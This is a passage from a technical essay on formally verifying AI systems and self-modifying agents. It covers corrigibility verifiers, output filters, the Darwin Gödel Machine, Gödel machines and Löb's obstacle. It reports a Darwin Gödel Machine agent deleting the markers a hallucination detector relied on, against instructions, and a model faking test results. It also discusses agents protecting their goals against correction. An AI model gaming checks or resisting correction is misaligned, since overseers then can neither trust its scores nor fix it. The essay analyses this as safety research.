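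Whether such a loop is undecidable depends on the agent's memory. If the model is deterministic, and the agent remembers only the latest 1,000 tokens and receives no new information from outside, it must return to an earlier text within about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ calls, so the question remains decidable. If the agent can write to files of unlimited size and the model follows instructions reliably, the agent can carry out any program, so the halting problem makes the question undecidable.

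The simplest remedy that Melo and colleagues suggest is a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps. The price is that the agent can't finish tasks that take longer. They also suggest giving the system a utility function of this form:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t until it exceeds every possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system maximises U, and they were trying to prove that a system has the goal its developers gave it. A counter outside the model guarantees halting whatever the model's goals are.

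### A finite horizon

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restricts the period that the verifier examines. Corrigibility roughly means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi proves that no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, then asks only whether it will do so within the next H steps. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island" and claims that a verifier can settle it quickly, under these assumptions:

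- The verifier has a full description of the agent and its environment, and can simulate both.
- It can recognise a violation when one occurs in the simulation.
- H is at most polynomial in the length of the description and the privacy settings.

The verifier runs many simulations of H steps each and scores each run 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. It adds random noise to each score to protect private data, and returns "safe" if the average of the noisy scores is below 1/4. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of a bad estimate. Stronger privacy requires more noise and therefore more runs. Nayebi considers this practical for horizons of thousands of tokens.

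However, this procedure doesn't decide the question as Nayebi defines it, because an agent is safe only if its probability of a violation within H steps is exactly 0. An agent that resists shutdown in 1% of runs isn't safe, but its average would be close to 0.01, and the verifier would almost always approve it. The proof also allows the estimate to be off by as much as 1/2, which is too much for a threshold of 1/4. More runs would fix that, but the test would still only distinguish agents that never violate corrigibility from those that violate it at least half the time.

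Adding more runs doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose an agent picks 100 true-or-false values at random and resists shutdown only if they solve a particular logic puzzle. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, the probability of a violation is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. A verifier that could always quickly tell such a probability from 0 could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

The finite horizon makes the exact question decidable, because a verifier can follow every possible sequence of random choices. But with one random bit per step and a horizon of 1,000 steps, there are about 10³⁰¹ sequences. The fast method gives only a statistical guarantee.

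Nayebi also claims that the verifier wouldn't need access to a developer's secret model weights. But in the proof, the developer sends no messages and the verifier runs the simulations alone, which requires access to the agent.

A finite horizon also leaves later behaviour unchecked. A pump controller with a step counter could behave correctly for 1,000 steps and then pick setting 3 at step 1,001, whatever the level. Engineers could switch the controller off after 1,000 steps, but if it keeps its counter, its first step after a restart will be dangerous. They must clear the memory at every restart or verify the controller from every memory state it could start in.

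### Building from verified parts

Developers can also restrict how they build a system. Melo and colleagues propose that developers start with a finite list of models that conform to the specification and operations that preserve conformity. Any system they assemble from this list also conforms, and they can assemble infinitely many.

For example, suppose pump controllers A and B both conform. A controller that always picks the lower of their two settings also conforms, as does one that always picks the higher, or one that follows A by day and B by night. But a controller that adds their settings might not conform, because if both pick 1 at level 230, the sum is 2. The list of operations can therefore include "lower", "higher" and "switch", but not "add".

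To verify a system built this way, a program only has to confirm that every part and operation is on the list. The work depends on the number of parts rather than the number of inputs. However, the method can't certify good systems built in other ways. If A and B both pick 0 at every level above 200, adding their settings is harmless, but the program can't approve the result because addition isn't on the list.

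Melo and colleagues show that combining finitely many neural network layers preserves halting, because each layer does a fixed amount of computation. They don't list the operations that preserve conformity. Such a list would be hard to write, because neural networks constantly add and multiply numbers, and addition doesn't preserve conformity even for the pump. Melo and colleagues leave the application to language models for future work.

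### Filtering every output

Melo and colleagues' other proposal avoids verifying the model altogether, by wrapping it in a filter:

1. Run the model M on the input i to get an output o.
2. Compute J(i, o).
3. If the result is 1, return o. Otherwise, return a fallback output that J is known to accept for i.

The whole system then conforms to J, even if nobody understands M. Melo and colleagues require M to halt, but the filter can handle an M that runs too long by returning the fallback after a deadline. Their simplest example is a classifier that should report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. If it returns 1.3, the filter can return 1 instead.

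The filter needs a J that a computer can evaluate for every output, and an acceptable fallback for every input. For the pump, setting 0 is always acceptable under the original rule. If the developers also required a setting of at least 1 whenever the level is below 50, the fallback would have to depend on the level. Running J takes extra time, and a system that often returns the fallback may not be very useful.

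Melo and colleagues regard defining J as the main practical difficulty. For language models, the closest existing example they give is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block potentially harmful outputs. But developers train these classifiers too, so a proof that every output passes them wouldn't show that the outputs meet the developers' specification.

An agent's actions can be acceptable individually but unacceptable together. If an agent may spend at most $1,000 in total, a filter that checks each payment separately will approve a hundred payments of $100. J therefore needs the payment history as part of its input. J then has to cover far more cases, though the filter still evaluates only those that occur.

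A filter also doesn't change the model's goals. If a network always picks full speed and the filter replaces this with 0 above level 200, the combined system conforms, but the network is unchanged. Showing that the network itself has the right goal still requires separate evidence.

### One machine or every finite machine?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, disputes Melo and colleagues' claim that making machines finite and guaranteeing that they halt solves the problem. The argument uses a theorem about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. For example, a railway network is a finite structure with stations as the objects and direct connections as the relation. The complete record of a computation that halts is also a finite structure.

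In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement is true in every finite structure. For any program p, one can write a statement that describes a complete record of p running until it halts. The record must start correctly, each step must follow from the one before, and p must halt at the last step. If p halts, some finite structure fits this description. If p never halts, none does, so the negation of the statement is true in every finite structure. A program that could decide which statements are true in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

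Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can verify any one fixed finite structure, but argues that a general AI system needs a guarantee for all possible finite hardware, because it might modify itself into any configuration.

A machine of known size has finitely many possible states, even if it modifies itself. The pump controller that rewrites its own table has 4²⁵⁶ possible tables, but each fits into the same 64 bytes, so rewriting the table only moves the machine from one of its states to another. If the developers know only an upper limit on the machine's size, such as the total memory of a data centre, the number of possible machines is still finite. They need a guarantee for all finite machines only if there is no limit on size.

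Even without a memory limit, the theorem doesn't rule out proofs of particular statements. For example, the proof about the controller that runs its operator's programs but lowers forbidden settings doesn't assume any memory limit, so it holds for hardware of any size.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about running time is stronger. Checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no verification method faster than exponential. But that conjecture rules out only polynomial-time methods, and some running times are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. PSPACE-hardness also describes how the required computation grows across an infinite family of cases, so it can't show that one particular machine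 is hard to check.

The article uses chess to illustrate the problem. Chess is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to search. Yet a computer can easily determine the outcome of every endgame with a king and rook against a lone king, because three pieces on 64 squares, with either side to move, give at most 524,288 positions, and no move can add a piece.

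## Following the claim through self-modification

Persistence means that every version M₀, M₁, M₂, … that the update rule U can produce conforms to the specification, so proving this for M₀ alone is not enough.

### What can change

How much of an old proof survives an update depends on what the update changes.

| What changes | Example with the pump | What is left of the old proof |
|---|---|---|
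| Memory | The controller adds a reading to its log | All of it, if it covers every possible content of the memory |
| Weights or other parameters | It rewrites an entry in its table | The parts that don't depend on the altered numbers |
| Code | It replaces the table lookup with a formula | Often nothing, because the proof followed the old code |
| Successors | It writes a program for a second pump | All of it for the old controller, but the new one needs its own proof |

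The line between memory and code is partly a convention. We can describe the pump controller as a series of tables, or as one fixed program that keeps a table in its memory. Under the second description, persistence means that the fixed program conforms over every possible history, which is no easier to prove. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws such a line for AI agents that rewrite their own code. It counts the code and any stored variants as changeable state, and treats the language model and the test results as outside resources.

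The standard way to prove persistence is by induction, which takes two steps:

1. Show that M₀ conforms.
2. Show that if a version conforms, so does every version that U can make from it.

Suppose the pump's update rule can rewrite only the entries for levels 0 to 200. The 55 entries that matter then never change, so checking each of them once at launch and reading the update rule is enough to prove that the claim will keep holding for all possible data. The controller can still keep adjusting the other 201 entries. If the update rule can rewrite itself, the proof must also show that the rule never removes this limit.

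### A controller whose future depends on another program

No program can decide persistence for every update rule, even when each version is trivial to check. To see why, take any program p and input x, which need have nothing to do with pumps. Give the controller a safe table with 0 in every entry, and enough storage to simulate p on x. At each update, the controller does the following:

1. It runs p on x for one more step.
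2. If p has not halted, it keeps the safe table.
3. If p has halted, it installs a table with 3 in every entry.

Anyone can read a version's whole table in 256 lookups. But all versions conform if and only if p never halts on x, so a program that could decide persistence for every such controller would decide the halting problem.

Persistence here is a Π⁰₁ claim, so running the updates would eventually reveal any failure but can't prove that none will occur. For example, if the program p searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, proving that this controller stays safe means proving the conjecture.

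Nobody has a reason to build this controller, and deleting the simulation makes persistence easy to prove. The argument also applies only to controllers with unlimited storage, since the question is decidable for a controller with fixed memory. A checker that inspected each new table before the controller used it would catch the unsafe one, even if nobody knew whether p halts.

Until the switch, every version has the same table and so picks the same settings. Versions 10 and 11 can behave identically even though only version 11 is about to become unsafe, so no one can predict the change by testing a version's current settings.

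### Can only unchanging systems be certified?

In the second half of the 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita makes the much stronger claim that a program can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This would exclude any general AI that keeps improving itself.

The argument uses a transition operator Φ, a program that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. Let P be a behavioural property, such as conformity to a specification that requires an answer. The preprint's Theorem 7 makes three assumptions:

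- If two programs behave alike, so do their next versions.
- A program that never answers lacks P, and so does its next version.
- Some program q has P, but its next version lacks it.

Say that Φ preserves a program's status if the program and its next version both have P or both lack it. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves its status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to preservation itself:

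1. By the first assumption, whether Φ preserves a program's status depends only on how the program behaves. Preservation is therefore a behavioural property.
2. Φ preserves the status of a program that never answers, because both versions lack P.
3. Φ does not preserve the status of q, which has P and then loses it.
4. Preservation is therefore a non-trivial behavioural property, and Rice's theorem makes it undecidable.

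This proof is correct, but its first assumption is restrictive. That assumption excludes the controller that simulates p, whose versions can behave alike and still have different futures. Real systems that edit their own code can also turn two programs that behave the same into quite different ones.

In Corollary 4, Gumbau Mezquita infers from Theorem 7 that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a program known to have P will also have it. This does not follow, because Theorem 7 covers all programs, including those whose present status is unknown, and their inclusion alone can make the question undecidable.

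The corollary fails for an operator Φ that turns every program into the same unsafe controller, which picks setting 3 at every level. All next versions behave alike, so the first assumption holds. A program that never answers lacks P before and after modification, while any conforming controller has P and loses it. The theorem therefore applies, and preservation is undecidable, because Φ preserves a program's status exactly when the program already violates the specification. But if a program is known to conform, its status is never preserved, so an algorithm that always returns "no" is correct for all such programs.

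The preprint's own example of a suitable operator has the same effect. In it, P is "answers every input", and the operator turns each program into a version that can answer only input 0. No program has P after that update, so the algorithm that always returns "no" is correct here too.

A different operator refutes Corollary 4's further claim that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. Under this operator, the next version runs the current one at level 0. If the current one picks 3 there, the next version picks 3 at every level. Otherwise, it picks 1 wherever the current version picks 0, and 0 wherever the current version picks anything else. All three assumptions hold, with q being a controller that picks 3 at level 0 and 0 everywhere else. If the first controller always picks 0, later versions alternate between always picking 1 and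 always picking 0. The behaviour never stops changing, yet checking two tables proves that every version conforms.

A weaker form of the corollary is true. For some operators, the next version's safety is undecidable even when the current version is provably safe. Suppose the input is a whole number i and the specification allows only the outputs 0 and 1. For any p and x, we can write a program that returns 0 if p is still running on x after i steps, and 1 if it has halted. This program always conforms. If the operator replaces every output of 1 with 3, the next version conforms exactly when p never halts on x. Developers who choose their own update rule can avoid such operators, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting Φ to a small set of permitted changes can avoid Theorem 7, though with some loss of self-improvement.

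Another of the preprint's theorems shows how repeated testing can fail. Suppose a verifier judges each version only by its outputs on a finite list of inputs, which may grow from one version to the next. Then some evolving system passes every check even though every version violates the specification, because each version behaves well on exactly the inputs the verifier will try. Gumbau Mezquita extends this result to every verifier that always halts, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier that reads code doesn't have this limit, as the pump controller that lowers its own forbidden settings shows.

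### Agents that someone else has changed

Nayebi designs an agent with five separate utilities, for deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, weighted so that safety outranks the task. Any new agent it creates must inherit all five unchanged. But an attacker could still overwrite them, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could verify an arbitrary agent after such an attack.

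Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. For any program p, Nayebi describes an agent that simulates p, does nothing while p runs, and takes one forbidden action if p halts. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when p halts, so a program that could decide the question for every agent would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi also shows that the question stays undecidable for agents that can consult the results of an oversight protocol, such as a debate between AI systems.

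The agent in this proof never modifies itself. The result is about attackers who can install any program, which means the developers must again verify arbitrary programs. It doesn't cover attackers who can alter only parts of the system.

For agents that do inherit the five utilities, Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation over T rounds, which allows for errors in learning the utilities and in planning. The bound is much weaker than it looks. The proof requires every safety margin to exceed

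2Rγ / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest possible reward in one round and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later round. The smallest margin is less than the weight on low impact, and R is more than four times that weight. It follows that γ must be below 1/9, so the agent must care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. The bound also contains a factor that grows like (1/γ)ᵀ. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, it guarantees something only if the errors are less than about a billionth of the smallest margin.

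### Would an agent protect its own goals?

Goals may also persist because the agent itself has a reason to keep them. An agent that judges every change by its present goals will usually reject a change to those goals, because a version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Tom Everitt and colleagues treated it formally in 2016.

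For example, suppose a pump controller at level 230 gives setting 0 a score of 5 and setting 3 a score of −20, because of the risk of overflow. It predicts that if it deleted the overflow penalty, the new version would pick setting 3, which is worth −20 by its present scores. Keeping the penalty leads to setting 0, which is worth 5, so it keeps the penalty.

For the general proof, let V(π) be the expected value of policy π by the agent's present goal u. A successor with goal u would choose the available policy with the highest V, π_u. A successor with another goal g would choose some policy π_g from the same set. Therefore V(π_u) ≥ V(π_g), so changing the goal can't increase V.

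This proof needs several assumptions, and each can fail:

- The agent judges the future by its present goal. An agent that instead maximises the reward it will later receive has a reason to replace its reward function with one that is easier to satisfy. Nayebi models this as an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward.
- The agent predicts that a new goal will change its behaviour. If it assumes that it will go on acting as before, it has no objection to changing the goal.
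- The goal affects the world only through the agent's choices. If an engineer will install a larger tank only for a controller without an overflow penalty, deleting the penalty may be worthwhile even by the present scores.
- The successor is an equally good planner whichever goal it has. If pursuing g would somehow make it more capable, π_g might come from a larger set of policies and score higher.
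- The agent carries out the change correctly. It may mean to keep its goal but make a mistake in the new code.

The inequality also allows ties. If the controller assigns zero probability to the level ever reaching 255, deleting the penalty there makes nothing worse by its own estimate, and it might do so to save memory. If that estimate is wrong, the controller has deleted a part of its goal that matters.

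Even when every assumption holds, the agent protects the goal it has, which may not be the one in the specification. An agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin would, by this argument, resist having its goal corrected. Self-interest therefore helps the developers only if the goal was right to begin with, and otherwise it works against them. The argument also has little bearing on systems that don't choose their own updates, such as a model whose weights are changed by an ordinary training algorithm.

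### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. Its system is a coding agent that edits its own Python code, including its tools and workflow. The agent does not modify its underlying language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments.

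Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it does well enough, a larger set.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it.

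A new agent doesn't have to score higher than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark scored lower than their own parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately keep weaker agents because these sometimes lead to better ones later.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The team also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and its gains soon tapered off.

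The clearest departure from what the developers wanted came in a separate experiment. The language model sometimes made up a record of running a test, including the result, without running anything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the system to reduce this, and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks. To detect fakes, the agent's code added special markers to its record whenever it really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating one. The team hid the detection code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

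One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. It had disabled the detector by removing the markers, and the model could still invent results. Another agent scored 1.67 without interfering with the detector.

The edit earned a perfect score on the formal test, but it broke a written instruction and didn't achieve what the developers wanted. It is less clear that the agent meant to cheat, because the edit replaced the text markers with a more structured record of the same tool calls and may have been an attempt to tidy up the code. But the system selects by score, so it would favour this change whatever the reason for it. The team found such cases more common when agents could see the detection code. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour, but warn that if a benchmark omits something the developers care about, repeated self-modification could make the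 problem worse.

Hiding the detector wasn't enough, because the markers it relied on were in code the agent could edit. When an update rule accepts changes by score, everything used to measure that score, including the logs, must be out of the system's reach. Even then, the score measures only how well a version did on the chosen tasks.

### Later self-modifying agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure writes the instructions for each self-modification. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite this procedure too. The language model, the method for choosing parent agents and the evaluation stay fixed in the main experiments.

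The new system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to its predecessor's. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71%, although the 0% was due to answers in the wrong format. Its score on designing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Its median scores on these last two tasks were higher than those of a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to them by hand, but the differences were not statistically significant.

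The improvement procedure itself also got better. When the researchers applied it to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, it produced agents that scored 0.630 within 50 rounds, while the original procedure's agents had a median score of 0. The evolved agents had begun to keep notes on the progress and failures of earlier versions. One note describes a version that, after an overcorrection, accepted 94% of papers and was 52% accurate, down from 61% two versions earlier.

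In their main results, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe no case like the deleted markers. They kept the final test tasks out of the agents' reach, but point out that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores used during development. They also say they have not shown that the agents' improvement can accelerate or continue without limit.

Other designs differ in how they choose or make changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The theorem concerns improvement by a chosen measure of success, so it wouldn't fix a measure that leaves out part of what the developers want.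 *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that bases each edit on comparisons across several tasks and lines of descent, whereas earlier systems typically based an edit on one agent's failure on one task.

Live-SWE-Agent, also in the 2026 survey, rewrites its own tools while working on a task. If a new version starts acting before its check finishes, nobody knows until then whether it conforms to the specification. Gumbau Mezquita calls this period an uncertified window, and the only way to avoid it is to make the system wait for the check.

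## When the system must prove that its successor keeps the goals

The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes based on tests, and one change that passed had disabled the developers' detector. The older program it is named after, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that approves rewrites, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile by its current goals.

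### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works in a formal system, here called T, whose axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's own initial program, including the proof searcher
- whatever is known about the environment, if only as probabilities
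- the utility function u, such as the expected sum of all future rewards, with computing time counted as a cost.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. These programs can only add axioms or apply rules of inference, so every line they write is a theorem of T. They can also propose a rewrite. The machine carries it out when a proof ends in this statement:

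u(run the rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is and keep searching)

Schmidhuber proves that if u can be formalised and T is consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal". This is because the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would find later, so the inequality would be false if it were better to wait for one of those. A pump controller built this way wouldn't accept a rewrite that saves a little power now if it ruled out a much better one later.

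"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this result, because the theorem compares the rewrite only with what the current searcher would go on to find, not with every possible program. The theorem also holds for a machine that never finds a proof and so never changes.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because the axioms must be true as well. Suppose one axiom is that the sensor's reading always equals the water level. If the sensor is stuck, T can still be consistent, but the machine may prove that removing a backup float switch would save power at no risk. The theorem is about u, so it helps the developers only if u agrees with what they want. If u leaves out flooding, the machine can prove that a change is better according to u even though the change causes a flood.

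Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. He is less worried about Rice's theorem, because a machine with a limited lifetime deals with a limited number of events. He also expects some improvements to be easy to prove without calculating either side of the inequality. His example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes hardly any time to install.

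In this example, a faster searcher lets the machine find proofs and act on them sooner. That is an improvement only if acting on those proofs is a good idea, so the machine needs some reason, provable in T, to expect that what it later proves in T will be true.

### Löb's theorem

Write Prov(X) for the statement that T contains a proof of X. This is a statement about finite texts, so T can express it. It seems that T should be able to prove "if Prov(X), then X" for every X, since this only amounts to trusting its own proofs. In 1955, Martin Löb proved that it can't:

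If T proves "if Prov(X), then X", then T proves X.

So unless T can prove X, it cannot prove that a proof of X would be reliable. If X is "0 = 1", the statement "if Prov(X), then X" amounts to the consistency of T, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses three facts about any formal system with enough arithmetic:

- (a) If T proves X, then T proves Prov(X), because checking a proof is a finite calculation that T can carry out.
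- (b) T proves that if Prov(X implies Y) and Prov(X), then Prov(Y), because joining the two proofs gives a proof of Y.
- (c) T proves that if Prov(X), then Prov(Prov(X)). This is fact (a), established inside T.

It also uses Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences. For any sentence X, this method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if Prov(L), then X".

Now suppose that T proves "if Prov(X), then X". The first five steps take place inside T.

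1. Assume Prov(L).
2. L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then X", so by (a) and (b), T has a proof of "if Prov(L), then X".
3. By (c), T also has a proof of Prov(L).
4. By (b), these two proofs combine into a proof of X, so Prov(X).
5. By the supposition, X follows. T has therefore proved "if Prov(L), then X".
6. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. By (a), T proves Prov(L).
8. Steps 5 and 7 together give X, so T proves X.

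### Two controllers and a storm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so the design repeats like tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward way to formalise such an agent fails, and they called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

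Suppose a storm is coming and a tank's pump needs one setting for the whole night. Controller M₁ takes an action only if it has proved in T that, if it does so, the tank won't overflow tonight. It can choose the setting itself or leave the choice to M₂, a faster controller that will receive the weather forecast at midnight. M₂ follows the same rule, also using T, and picks the first setting it can prove safe. T contains a model of the tank that can be used to calculate whether a setting causes an overflow under a given forecast. Setting 0 is always provably safe, so M₂'s search will end.

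M₂ is as careful as M₁, so handing over ought to be fine. M₁ can read M₂'s code and try to argue in T:

1. M₂ will pick some setting s.
2. M₂ picks s only if T has a proof of X, where X is "if M₂ picks s, the tank won't overflow tonight".
3. Therefore X is true.
4. Therefore the tank won't overflow tonight.

Step 3 goes from Prov(X) to X, and Löb's theorem allows that only if T already proves X. Suppose setting 3 would flood the tank. M₂ could pick it only after finding a proof that it wouldn't. The flood would then disprove the same statement, so T would be inconsistent. Anyone who believes T is consistent can conclude that M₂ won't pick setting 3. But T doesn't prove its own consistency, so M₁ can't use this argument, and its rule forbids it from handing over to M₂.

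M₁ could instead work through M₂'s entire search under every possible forecast, but then it would have done all of M₂'s work in advance. Using an exact copy of M₁ as the successor wouldn't help either. M₁'s difficulty is odd because M₂ would in fact have chosen a safe setting.

The obstacle arises only when a system must rely on its successor's own proofs to approve that successor. If M₂'s last instruction lowers any setting above 1 to 1, and settings 0 and 1 are both provably safe tonight, M₁ can approve M₂ by checking that instruction alone.

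The problem also arises when a machine receives a report of a proof. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine with an assistant that only proves theorems. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but when the assistant reports a proof of X, the machine learns only that X is provable, Prov(X), and can't infer X from that. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

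A simple fix is to let the machine act on Prov(X) wherever it may act on X, but this isn't enough for claims about every step. A controller may be able to prove that, for each n, T proves "no overflow at step n", but not that there will never be an overflow. Weaver shows that every consistent T with enough arithmetic has a gap of this kind. One example uses the statements "the n-th text is not a proof in T of 0 = 1", one for each n. T can prove that each of these statements has a proof, because either the n-th text is not such a proof, which a finite check confirms, or it is one, and then T proves everything. If T could always infer "every case is true" from "each case is provable", it would prove its own consistency.

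### Weaker successors and fixed parts

The most direct way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Suppose T₁ is some system T₀ with the added axioms "if T₀ proves X, then X", for every X, and T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way. A controller that works in T₂ can approve a successor that works in T₁, which can approve one that works in T₀. The controller that works in T₀ can't approve a successor that relies on proofs in T₀. A machine meant to rewrite itself a thousand times would have to start with T₁₀₀₀, and it could prove less after each rewrite.

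Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make only modest claims for them in their draft's abstract, and leave open how a self-modifying agent should decide when dealing with probabilities.

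Developers can also keep part of the system fixed. One commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 forum post about a research project on tiling agents, suggests assuming a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, with everything below it free to become very capable. Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. However, the fixed part can't improve, and any mistake in it stays.

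### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's main proposal is to add the notion of assertibility to the formal system. A statement X is assertible, written Assert(X), if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The axioms include "if X, then Assert(X)", but not the reverse, "if Assert(X), then X".

The reverse axiom would produce a contradiction. Take a sentence N that is equivalent to "N is not assertible". If N were true, it would be assertible by the first axiom, but also not assertible, so N must be false. With the reverse axiom, N would be true if it were assertible, so N is not assertible. But N is equivalent to that statement, so N is also true. Without the reverse axiom, the argument stops at "N is false", without a contradiction.

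The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that whenever X would permit the machine to take an action, Assert(X) permits it too. If the assistant reports a proof of X, the machine can derive Assert(X) and act without checking the proof. The rule also lets the machine act on claims about every step, because if each case is provable, the system can derive that the general claim is assertible.

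Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the extended system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible. Consistency alone wouldn't be enough. For example, ordinary arithmetic with the added false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent system, but its extended version proves Assert(0 = 1). It follows that every statement is assertible, so the machine would have permission to do anything. The designers who install Weaver's rule therefore have to know that the original system is sound, which that system can't prove.

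Another drawback is that the machine must use a weaker logic. It cannot assume that a statement about assertibility is either true or false, and it cannot infer X from Assert(X).

A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant, because M₁ has to vouch for all of M₂'s future judgements at once. Weaver's solution gives each controller a slightly different standard. M₁ must prove that its action makes the goal "assertibly assertibly … assertible", with the word repeated κ₁ times. M₂ must do the same with κ₂ repetitions, one fewer than κ₁, and the number keeps falling by one for each later controller, without end. Ordinary whole numbers would eventually reach zero, so these are "nonstandard" numbers, which Weaver suggests thinking of as very large and unspecified. The added axioms are still consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and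 a large enough κ₁ satisfies any finite number of them.

Weaver assumes rather than proves that the earlier theorems carry over to this system. The rule also doesn't obviously exclude an endless series of handovers in which no system ever does the work, because M₁ only has to show that M₂ will take some licensed action, and activating M₃ is an action. This may be harmless if the goal is never to let the tank overflow, but not if the goal is to fill it by morning.

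### Logics of knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to avoid the problem using logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. In these logics, "the agent knows X" behaves much like Prov(X). The standard ones have counterparts of facts (a), (b) and (c), so if the agent can reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows. They also have an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. This axiom and Löb's theorem together imply that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods.

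Ahrenbach drops the counterpart of (c), the principle that an agent who knows something always knows that it knows it, along with the same principle for belief. Step 3 of the proof of Löb's theorem then fails. He replaces these principles with the requirement only that when the agent believes a statement, it finds it reasonable that it knows the statement. In a second version, the agent need only find that at least some evidence supports its knowing the statement.

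This blocks Löb's theorem, but another contradiction remains. It comes from a sentence K that is equivalent to "the agent doesn't know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know K, which makes K true. But this proves K, and in Ahrenbach's logics the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent does know K. The argument never uses (c). Ahrenbach insists that realistic agents can handle self-referential sentences, so his logics of knowledge need a further restriction. The belief part alone doesn't produce this contradiction, because beliefs can be false.

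We also can't drop (c) for M₁, because M₁ acts on formal proofs, and any system with enough arithmetic to check its own proofs satisfies (c) automatically. Dropping (c) may be sensible in a model of people, who don't always know what they know.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the phenomenon either. Ahrenbach describes a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which Andrew Critch published in 2016 and applied to cooperation between programs. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If T had a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. T proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate.

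### Smarter successors and probabilities

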